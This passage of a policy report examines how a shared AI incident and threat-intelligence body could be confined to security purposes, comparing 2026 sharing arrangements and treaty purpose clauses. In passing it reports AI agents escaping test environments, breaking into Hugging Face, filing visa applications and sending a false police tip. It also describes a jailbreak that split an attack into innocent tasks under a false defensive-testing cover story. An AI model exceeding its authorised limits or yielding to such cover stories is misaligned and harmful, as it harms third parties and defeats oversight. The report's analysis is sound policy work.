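# Limiting a Shared AI Incident and Threat-Intelligence Body to Security Purposes

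## What the body would share, and what it means to limit its mandate

An AI incident and threat-intelligence body is an organisation through which AI developers, other companies and governments warn one another about dangers from AI systems and dangers to them. Some of the warnings concern an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Others carry threat intelligence: information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit, shared so that others can defend themselves. Banks, airlines and electricity companies already run bodies of this kind for their own industries, often under the American name Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). For AI the arrangements are newer and looser. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, made the case for an AI "threat fusion center". In November 2026 several governments and AI companies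 endorsed a French-led declaration that promises "early warning systems" for serious incidents but binds nobody, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

A channel built for warnings about hackers could also carry a rival's trade secrets, evidence for a regulator, or the names of a government's critics. The founders of bodies that run such channels therefore write mandate limits, which are rules that restrict what the body may do, for whom, or for what purpose.

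### One warning, from detection to publication

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its programming tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were almost certainly a Chinese state-sponsored group. They tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. To get past Claude's safeguards, they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent and told the model it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. All of this, including the attribution, is Anthropic's own account of how its product was misused.

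Over the next ten days Anthropic's investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. The company published the case on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, now lists the campaign and uses Anthropic's label for the group, GTG-1002.

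Two months is a long time for a rival developer to wait, because the same attackers may also be its customers. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how an Anthropic report exposing an influence operation that year allowed OpenAI to link the operation to an actor it had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made that connection from a published report, without a special body, so the case for a body rests on speed and on the details that developers will not publish.

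If such a body had existed in September 2025, Anthropic could within days have sent it the cover story, the pattern of small tasks and whatever identified the operators' accounts. The body's staff would have passed the warning to other developers and to governments. The developers could have searched their own logs for the same pattern, and the governments could have alerted likely targets and perhaps added what their intelligence services knew.

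### Sharing, reporting and response

That path mixes activities that officials and companies often treat as one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them. (The Forum is an association of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.)

The Forum defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in which developers, researchers and governments all give and receive information. It is usually voluntary and not tied to a particular event. In incident reporting, information goes one way, typically from a company to a designated authority, within a set period after an event that meets set criteria. A law, regulation or order normally requires the report, although a company can also report voluntarily. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering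 from it in real time. The affected developer's technical, legal and security staff lead the response, and consultants or, in serious cases, government agencies may join them. The Forum attaches no general legal duty to response, and legal obligations arise mainly where reporting rules require the developer to deal with an agency.

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic's account bans were response and its publication was sharing. Its contact with the authorities would count as reporting if a law required it and as sharing otherwise. The company's phrase "coordinated with authorities" does not make clear whether any law did.

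How the information is labeled determines who can demand it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already limits its mandate by taking no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute. The Forum argues that companies will rationally withhold information if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. Its members benefit from that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible, because a company's lawyers will ask what consequences a voluntary disclosure could have before they approve it.

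### What the warnings contain

The most familiar contents are attacker indicators, such as malware names, web domains and server addresses, which help a defender recognise an attacker seen elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes many in its account of GTG-20006, a group that the company connects with Russian espionage and that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Indicators are easy to share but go out of date. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. A list of signatures that reaches other defenders two weeks late may therefore describe tools the attacker no longer uses.

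Vulnerabilities are flaws in software or AI models that an attacker could exploit. They last longer than indicators and do more damage in the wrong hands. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in current use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the knowledge spread unevenly. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed a briefing and added, "we can't give you all the details yet". Everyone else was advised to move to newer encryption standards.

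Jailbreaks, or ways around safeguards, are a special sort of vulnerability. The cover story about defensive testing is one example. Information about it is dual-use, because a developer can use it to train a model to recognize the story, but a criminal can also try the story on a model that hasn't had that training.

Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused them. The Forum's list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber attacks, and the capacity to act autonomously. A finding of this kind about an unreleased model is a safety warning, and competitors can also learn from it how far along the model is.

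Another category is near misses, events that narrowly stopped short of harm. The Forum expects many of them to fall below the threshold for formal reporting and considers voluntary channels better suited to them. They are probably the hardest material to obtain, because outsiders who see no harm have no reason to ask about them.

A single threat report can mix security matters with commercial ones. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance of dissidents and "distillation", the practice of training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports both a suspected Russian spying campaign and an accusation that Chinese AI firms tried to replicate Claude in its opening sentence. The spying is clearly a security matter. The copying may be one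 too if the copy lacks the original's safeguards, but the accusation is also a company's complaint about its competitors. A body that received both would need a rule for handling the complaint.

### Purpose, membership and use

A purpose test would limit the body's mandate by admitting or excluding an activity, or a piece of information, according to the purpose it serves. The body's staff would apply the test when a warning arrives. A warning about GTG-1002 would pass easily. The distillation complaint might fail, or the staff might accept a description of the technique and remove the names of the accused firms.

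A membership rule sets the conditions for joining the body, keeping access and losing it. The staff next apply it to decide who receives the warning. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which seems a good reason to keep Chinese companies off the distribution list, but attackers use Chinese models too. In its 2025 report, OpenAI mentions users who asked its model what further automation they could achieve with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's system. Excluding companies by nationality would shut out that developer, which is well placed to spot such users. If membership depended on conduct instead, the developer could join, but someone would have to prove misconduct before it could be expelled.

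A use restriction governs what recipients may do with the information. Suppose the warning about the cover story reaches a rival developer, a regulator and an intelligence service. The rival can search its logs for the pattern, or tell customers that Claude is unsafe. The regulator can warn potential victims, or open a case against Anthropic for weak safeguards. The intelligence service can protect its own networks, or try the cover story on someone else's model. The Forum's agreement is meant to prevent such misuse by permitting only listed uses for safety and security.

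Who applies each limit matters more than how it is worded. The body's own staff apply a purpose test or a membership rule when they review a file, but a use restriction depends on what other people do with the information later, which the body may be unable to see.

### Originator control and the Traffic Light Protocol

Governments and security teams already have ways to control information after they share it. Under originator control, recipients need the supplier's consent to pass information on or put it to a new use. The US version appears in *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Recipients of intelligence that carries the marking may share it within their own organisation and with its headquarters. They need the originator's advance permission to send it further, and they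 also need permission to take "investigative, operational, or legal action" based on it.

A veto of this kind can delay an urgent warning, and ODNI's guidance includes several provisions to prevent that. Originators must review a request within three days and should generally not take more than seven to decide. If the recipient has to act immediately, for instance to make an arrest, the limit is 24 hours. Originators must give written reasons for a refusal, and the recipient can appeal as far as the Director. Originators must also separate the substance of a report from anything that would expose its source, which lets the substance be shared more freely.

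Originator control also does not have to be the default. American agencies long followed a "third-agency rule", which required an agency to get the originating agency's approval before passing on its classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sharing other-agency classified information* reverses that default for newer documents: the receiving agency may pass them to another agency or US entity that meets the access requirements, unless the originator has marked them otherwise. An AI body would face the same choice. Requiring consent for every transfer would reassure the companies that supply information, but it would delay everyone waiting for it.

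For unclassified information, defenders mostly rely on the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that senders use to tell recipients how far they may share a document. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol and published the current version in August 2022. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains what each label means for an ISAC or similar group.

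| Label | Who may receive the information | What the sharing group may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the original exchange | Pass it to nobody |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | Ask the originator before passing it to members |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Management may pass it to members; an ordinary member may not |
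| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Pass it to members who belong to that community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

If a developer labels a jailbreak TLP:AMBER, an intelligence service could still receive it without anyone breaking the protocol. CISA's guide allows a cybersecurity official in a government agency to forward AMBER material to national security partner agencies that need to know it, relabelled AMBER+STRICT. A developer who objects to this has to choose the stricter label at the start or write an explicit caveat. GREEN material can also spread further than the sender expects, because recipients should take "community" to mean everyone who works in cyber defence unless the sender defines it.

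The bigger gap is that the labels restrict who can receive information but mostly not how recipients use it. CISA notes that recipients of AMBER+STRICT material may use it to protect outside organisations, as long as they do not share it with them. Senders can add conditions on use, and one of the guide's sample caveats bars a security contractor from using the information for its other clients. Without such a caveat, a GREEN label does not stop a competitor from studying a warning for commercial advantage. The labels also have no legal force. CISA says they do not override freedom-of-information laws, and the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits US agencies to honour them only "when not in conflict with existing law or policy".

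An AI body also could not simply copy the intelligence agencies' stronger model. ODNI's system covers only classified intelligence, and the Director can settle disagreements between agencies, while competing companies in several countries have no one with that authority over them.

### Who wants limits, and who distrusts them

Developers want limits because they would be handing over evidence of their own failures. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Developers also worry about leaks, because attackers can use a leaked jailbreak until the developer fixes the model. American law already addresses some of these concerns. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) lists the protections that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives to companies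 that share cyber-threat indicators under its conditions. These include safeguards for proprietary information, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and a ban on use in regulatory enforcement. But CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the Act was due to expire the following month.

Governments have a different fear, that sharing a warning will expose how they got the information. If a warning names an attacker's server, the attacker may realize that somebody has been watching it and move. ODNI's guidance justifies originator control on the ground that some intelligence can let an adversary identify the source or method behind it and take countermeasures. A government that cannot control where its information goes will contribute little, or will contribute conclusions that nobody else can check.

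Citizens would have no seat in the body, although some of the information would be about them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister and with editing status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Chinese law enforcement was making a sustained effort to suppress dissent. Few people will object to that disclosure, but the same method of examining a user's requests, inferring a purpose and telling others would work just as well against a dissident. A government inside the body could describe its critics as an influence operation and ask developers to close their accounts. The legal protections add to this concern because, as CNA notes, the 2015 Act also protects defensive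 monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

The objection to narrow limits is that they can protect companies from the public as well as from their rivals. During 2026 OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents had escaped their intended confines. CNA reports that the disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. If a confidential body had existed, a company could have told its peers promptly and obeyed every rule without informing anyone else. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the French-led declaration will never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow it up. He was criticizing voluntary commitments in general, but his criticism would apply even more strongly to a body whose members may not use what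 they learn for enforcement.

The objection is serious, and the distinction between sharing and reporting only partly answers it. If a regulator can obtain the same facts through a separate reporting duty, oversight suffers little when the body's copy of a warning cannot be used against the company that sent it. Where no such duty exists, the ban shields the company from oversight. Whether a use restriction is acceptable therefore depends partly on laws that the body does not write or administer.

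Older international and security bodies have left plenty of evidence about whether limits hold once people have reasons to ignore them, though some of it is more useful than the rest. A founding text shows what its drafters intended. ODNI's three-day deadline, for example, shows that somebody worried about delay, but not whether originators meet the deadline. Decided cases, including disputes over membership, show how officials applied the text when the facts were awkward. An audit can show compliance, at least in the files the auditors opened. A breach shows one way a limit fails, but a single breach is poor evidence of how often that happens.

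## AI sharing arrangements in 2026 and the limits they state

None of the main arrangements announced by late November 2026 is a working body in which frontier developers and several governments exchange warnings about AI. Developers have an agreement among themselves. The US government has opened or planned several channels to its own industry and has agreed with China on a communication line for serious incidents. The French-led declaration of that month attracted both governments and companies, but it is not binding. The founders of these arrangements have mostly explained their aims. Few have written down what a recipient may not do with a warning, and fewer have written down the consequences for breaking those limits.

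### Agreements among companies

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement comes closest to a real use restriction, because members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. Its parties are frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

No government is a party to the agreement, so the list cannot bind an agency that gets the same information another way. The Forum also does not appear to have announced a penalty for members that ignore the list. A wronged company could perhaps sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to discover the misuse, which is hard to detect from outside a competitor's research department.

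A larger group of companies has drafted something with firmer deadlines. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, asked for public comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The sponsors are the members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, more than 120 technology organisations according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped to write the proposal. It also gives the timetable that members would be expected to follow:

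- 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" exposure of data;
- four business days to report an incident to the exchange; and
- 30 days to publish a preliminary report, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".

The last deadline is in tension with the draft's principle that companies report incidents and near misses confidentially. A company that wants to keep a failure private could cite legal constraints for a long time, and its own lawyers would presumably decide what those constraints are. The exchange would need someone with the power to reject that excuse. The draft provides for independent governance in which no single vendor can control the findings, but the published principles do not include a power to overrule a member.

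SAFE's purpose is shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the exchange would analyse incidents collaboratively and might publish reusable tests, detection rules and guidance on incident response. This is a rough purpose test because it tells members why the exchange wants their reports, but it does not yet restrict how members use them. Nothing in the principles stops a member from reading a competitor's report and adjusting its own products or marketing. The Linux Foundation also promises to respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so a company gains no immunity by reporting to SAFE.

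The membership is the larger weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, although their models were behind the best-known cases of AI agents escaping from test environments. The alliance does include Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. An exchange among these members would learn of such a case from the victim, which knows what the agents did to its servers but not what the agents were instructed to do or why the developer's monitoring missed them.

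### Gold Eagle

The most developed American channel is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for vulnerabilities to avoid duplicated work, finds and validates vulnerabilities, and helps to get patches written and distributed.

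This narrow mandate leaves out most of what an AI incident body would handle. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley that Mondaq republished, points out that reporting a vulnerability through Gold Eagle is separate from reporting an active cybersecurity incident, for which companies should keep using the existing channels. AI matters to Gold Eagle chiefly as a tool for finding software flaws, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos now find them faster than people can fix them.

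The order contains no rule on what the participating agencies may do with the vulnerabilities they receive. This matters because the NSA both defends American systems and spies on foreign ones, and an unpatched flaw is useful for either job. The drafters evidently considered misuse of the models that would find these vulnerabilities, because Section 3 calls for rules on the government's use of those models. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That access is subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", along with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

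A company that objected to the government's conduct would get little help from the order, which ends with the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. Other law may still apply. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that the agency has statutory authority to receive, "for a cybersecurity purpose," information about vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure. That wording limits the purposes for which CISA may receive information, but it does not settle how the Treasury or the NSA may later use it.

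When the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle's launch on 14 July, it stated no limits on use and no sanctions. It named the agencies, described the partners as open-source software projects and critical infrastructure companies, and reported that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the government had not identified the participants, explained how long findings would stay inside the programme, or said whether a software company could tell its own customers about a flaw that the programme had found.

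A hospital running vulnerable software wants to know at once, while the programme's managers want as few people as possible to know until a patch exists. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior White House official told reporters that in July the managers were still building a way to share information about vulnerabilities without leaks.

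The same official told reporters that Gold Eagle depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share cyber-threat information, and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law's renewal. Wiley's lawyers were more cautious about whether the Act covers everything participants would do. They suggested that contracts or government policies might have to protect any activity it does not cover.

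Outside experts worry more about leaks than about misuse by the agencies. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target for adversaries". She also doubted that the Treasury was the right place for the clearinghouse. Researchers and software makers have working relationships with CISA, and they have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center, the vulnerability-handling group at Carnegie Mellon University whose platform Gold Eagle uses for intake. Alex Stamos of the AI security firm Corridor saw no need for the clearinghouse. Both work in the private market that Gold Eagle has entered, so they have a stake in the matter. Even so, Moussouris's point about centralisation applies to any body of this kind, and restricting how the data may be used does not prevent its theft.

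### A planned centre and a council without a shield

The Trump administration first promised a different body from Gold Eagle. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would set up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its stated purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, was to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. Existing ISACs each serve an industry, such as banking or health care, but the AI-ISAC would serve a technology that all of those industries use, so its membership would be much harder to define.

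In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional" document about the centre was moving through the government and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, officials were weighing several options and looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. That balance is the central question about the centre's mandate, because companies will tell a body they run themselves things they would not tell a government office. Andersen also said he wanted to get the relationship right so that industry would not feel the need to build a separate group, and six months later the Linux Foundation published SAFE.

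For older kinds of threat, the government has restored a forum but not its most valued feature, liability protection. DHS used to bring officials and infrastructure companies together through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which it dismantled in 2025. The council's liability protection let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Its successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the DHS filing that established ANCHOR-CI omits this protection.

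Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the problem. Health-ISAC represents companies that would benefit from the shield, but his complaint is credible. When companies in the same industry meet to discuss what they will and won't do about a threat, an antitrust lawyer may see them as coordinating their business. ANCHOR-CI covers cyber and physical threats generally, without focusing on AI. If DHS builds the AI-ISAC on the same legal footing, frontier developers would face the problem more acutely because they are so few and compete so directly.

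### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the White House went from inviting AI incident reports to demanding them. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, the new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI) declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force, at its first formal meeting, asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a procedure for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and similar events to the government.

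The next day, 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. The demand for immediate disclosure came with no published procedure, and Hoefer does not identify a law that makes this "must" binding.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies' document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. If an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition serves as a purpose test because it separates control failures from ordinary hacking before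 anyone files a report.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that developers who follow the practices send details of control incidents and near misses to two centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. NIST writes standards, and its only obvious use for details of a developer's weaknesses is to help others avoid them. The NSA, however, could learn from the same report how to make a foreign developer's agent misbehave. The accounts of the practices mention no rule against this. Michael's process might contain one, but it had not appeared when Hoefer wrote in early November.

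Hoefer is more concerned about courts. A candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, the same facts a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want to establish. His worry applies especially to these practices because they involve so much documentation: tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to write less.

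The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, shows the gaps between these American channels. The attackers instructed Claude, so the case would not count as a control incident. Gold Eagle might accept the cover story used to jailbreak Claude, if officials read "vulnerability" broadly enough to include a jailbreak, but it would have no use for the operators' account details. The AI-ISAC would be the natural recipient, but nobody has announced its opening. The remaining option is the process Michael is designing. It is supposed to cover hacks and jailbreaks as well as runaway agents, but nobody outside the government has seen its terms.

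### Washington and Beijing

The US–China channel began as an American proposal. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States kept its export controls on advanced chips out of the proposal. This was a kind of mandate limit, and probably a necessary one, because each side would have a reason to withhold warnings if the channel were also used to negotiate trade.

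Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the channel later that week. The White House said the channel was meant to help de-escalate serious incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom observed in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or specify what information each side would send. Washington calls the accompanying talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

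In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent described exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on preserving human control, as well as a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would be reportable or what the recipient of an alert should do. China's public summary did not list the work areas Bessent described.

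Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* does not mention the incident channel. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions it only as background, as part of a dialogue in which the countries can notify each other of threats. So the channel's threshold and staffing remained unannounced as of 20 November, though officials may have settled them privately.

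Researchers who follow the talks have suggested where the threshold might lie. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents met Triolo's threshold when they broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and perhaps again when one of them entered an Australian government health data portal, but on the facts made public, neither incident was nearly as serious as Chan's example.

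Triolo also argues that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot share incidents it does not know about. So far, the American system consists of the Super Intelligence Force's demand and the agencies' voluntary practices. He adds that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Neither has published anything on this. If one country reported that its model had escaped its controls, the other would learn something about that model's abilities. The recipient could use this information to prepare its defences or to judge how far behind it is, and an agreement without terms on use permits both.

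### Wider coalitions, and how much experts want one

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that convenes leaders on security questions, wants to build a broader arrangement called the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC). Participants include Microsoft, the Cyber Threat Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance and Orange Cyberdefense, according to CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats*. One of INTAiC's two workstreams will maintain a regularly updated reference on how AI is changing cyber threats. The other will develop independent experts who can assess frontier models' cyber capabilities, so that governments rely less on developers' own claims.

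Neither workstream is a warning channel. The reference will focus on attackers' capabilities and patterns of misuse rather than isolated incidents. This also makes it safer to share, because a description of a trend reveals fewer secrets than a case file. INTAiC hopes to create an international quick-response coalition of governments and businesses, which would be close to the missing incident and threat-intelligence body. The coalition is still only an aim, and the public account of the network gives no terms for joining it or for using what its members learn.

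The French-led declaration of November 2026 has the right signatories and promises early warning systems, but it does not create an institution. Hersman's proposed "threat fusion center" would be one. In American usage, a fusion centre is an office where staff from several agencies pool what they know. The model would suit AI because a developer sees the misuse of its own product and an intelligence service may know who is responsible. It could also give intelligence officers access to companies' confidential reports, so its founders would have to set use restrictions from the start.

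Security specialists appear to want some kind of sharing body. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and experts in fields including AI, cybersecurity and national security. They held structured interviews, then refined the results at a cross-sector workshop. The participants identified areas where progress would improve AI security and rated them on importance and cost-effectiveness. "Advance information and incident sharing" ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

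The five areas that ranked above it on cost-effectiveness help explain the drop. The participants put a public hub of security resources first, followed by specifications for red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and playbooks for incident response. A risk framework for AI agents and research on how an AI system might attack its own infrastructure came next. A small team could produce most of these as documents, but a sharing system needs permanent staff, secure equipment and legal agreements, and it is of little use until enough companies join.

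The ranking is limited evidence because it comes from only twenty-odd people and doesn't show how close second place was to first. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclosed that Irregular could profit from several recommendations, including the red-teaming specifications. They did not list information sharing among these, so the conflict bears less on that result. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, also had independent reviewers examine the paper, and the reviewers knew about the disclosure.

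The participants endorsed a short description of "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among laboratories, industry and government. This does not show support for any particular mandate, because a laboratory executive and an intelligence official could both rate the description highly while disagreeing about the issues this report covers.

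### Stated terms and actual conduct

SAFE's deadlines are the only terms described here that outsiders can compare with companies' current practice. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, has compiled 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. SAFE would allow 30 days for a preliminary public report. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12 per cent identified the exact model and version. The list omits incidents that companies never disclosed, so the true record is probably worse.

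A body could meet a deadline of this kind and still warn people late, depending on when the clock starts. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew of the problem. A rule that counts from discovery would have treated Anthropic as reasonably prompt, and it would also reward companies that make little effort to find incidents.

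A stated purpose is weaker evidence than a deadline because nobody can time compliance with it. The White House's statement that Gold Eagle exists to get software patched does not show whether the NSA kept a useful flaw to itself or whether a participating company studied a competitor's weaknesses. Nor does the lack of published limits show that an agency has none, since it may follow strict internal rules. Finding out how participants used a warning would require inspecting records of who opened it and what they did next, and none of the public terms described above provides for that.

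In the table, "not stated" means the public descriptions contain no such rule, and "unpublished" means the organisers have not released the terms.

| Arrangement | Members | Stated purpose | Use restrictions | Legal protection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Frontier developers | Safety and security | Listed uses only | 2015 Act, for cyber-threat information | Unpublished |
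| SAFE (draft) | Open Secure AI Alliance; not OpenAI or Anthropic | Shared learning from incidents and near misses | Confidential reporting; no limit on members' own use stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies and volunteers from industry; full list unpublished | Finding and patching software vulnerabilities | Not stated | 2015 Act, extent uncertain | Not stated |
| AI-ISAC (planned, as of February 2026) | Unpublished | Sharing AI-security threat information across critical infrastructure | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
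| ANCHOR-CI | US government and infrastructure companies | Discussing cyber and physical threats | Not stated | Former council's liability protection omitted | Not stated |
| Super Intelligence Force process | AI developers reporting to US officials | Flagging breaches, hacks and other incidents | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| US–China channel | Two governments | De-escalating serious AI incidents | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
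| INTAiC | Companies, security groups and researchers; governments invited | Assessing AI cyber threats | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| French-led declaration | Several governments and AI companies | Includes early warning of serious incidents | Not stated | Not stated | None; not binding |

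## Purpose clauses in treaties: nuclear, chemical, aviation and health bodies

Governments have written purpose tests into treaties for decades, mostly in one of four ways. They ban a particular purpose, permit certain purposes and check the facts against them, give an activity a single objective, or set a threshold above which a state must warn others. All four wordings leave doubtful cases, and the treaties differ considerably in who decides them.

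### A forbidden end: the IAEA Statute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. The same technology can help a country build a bomb, so Article II of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) requires the Agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose".

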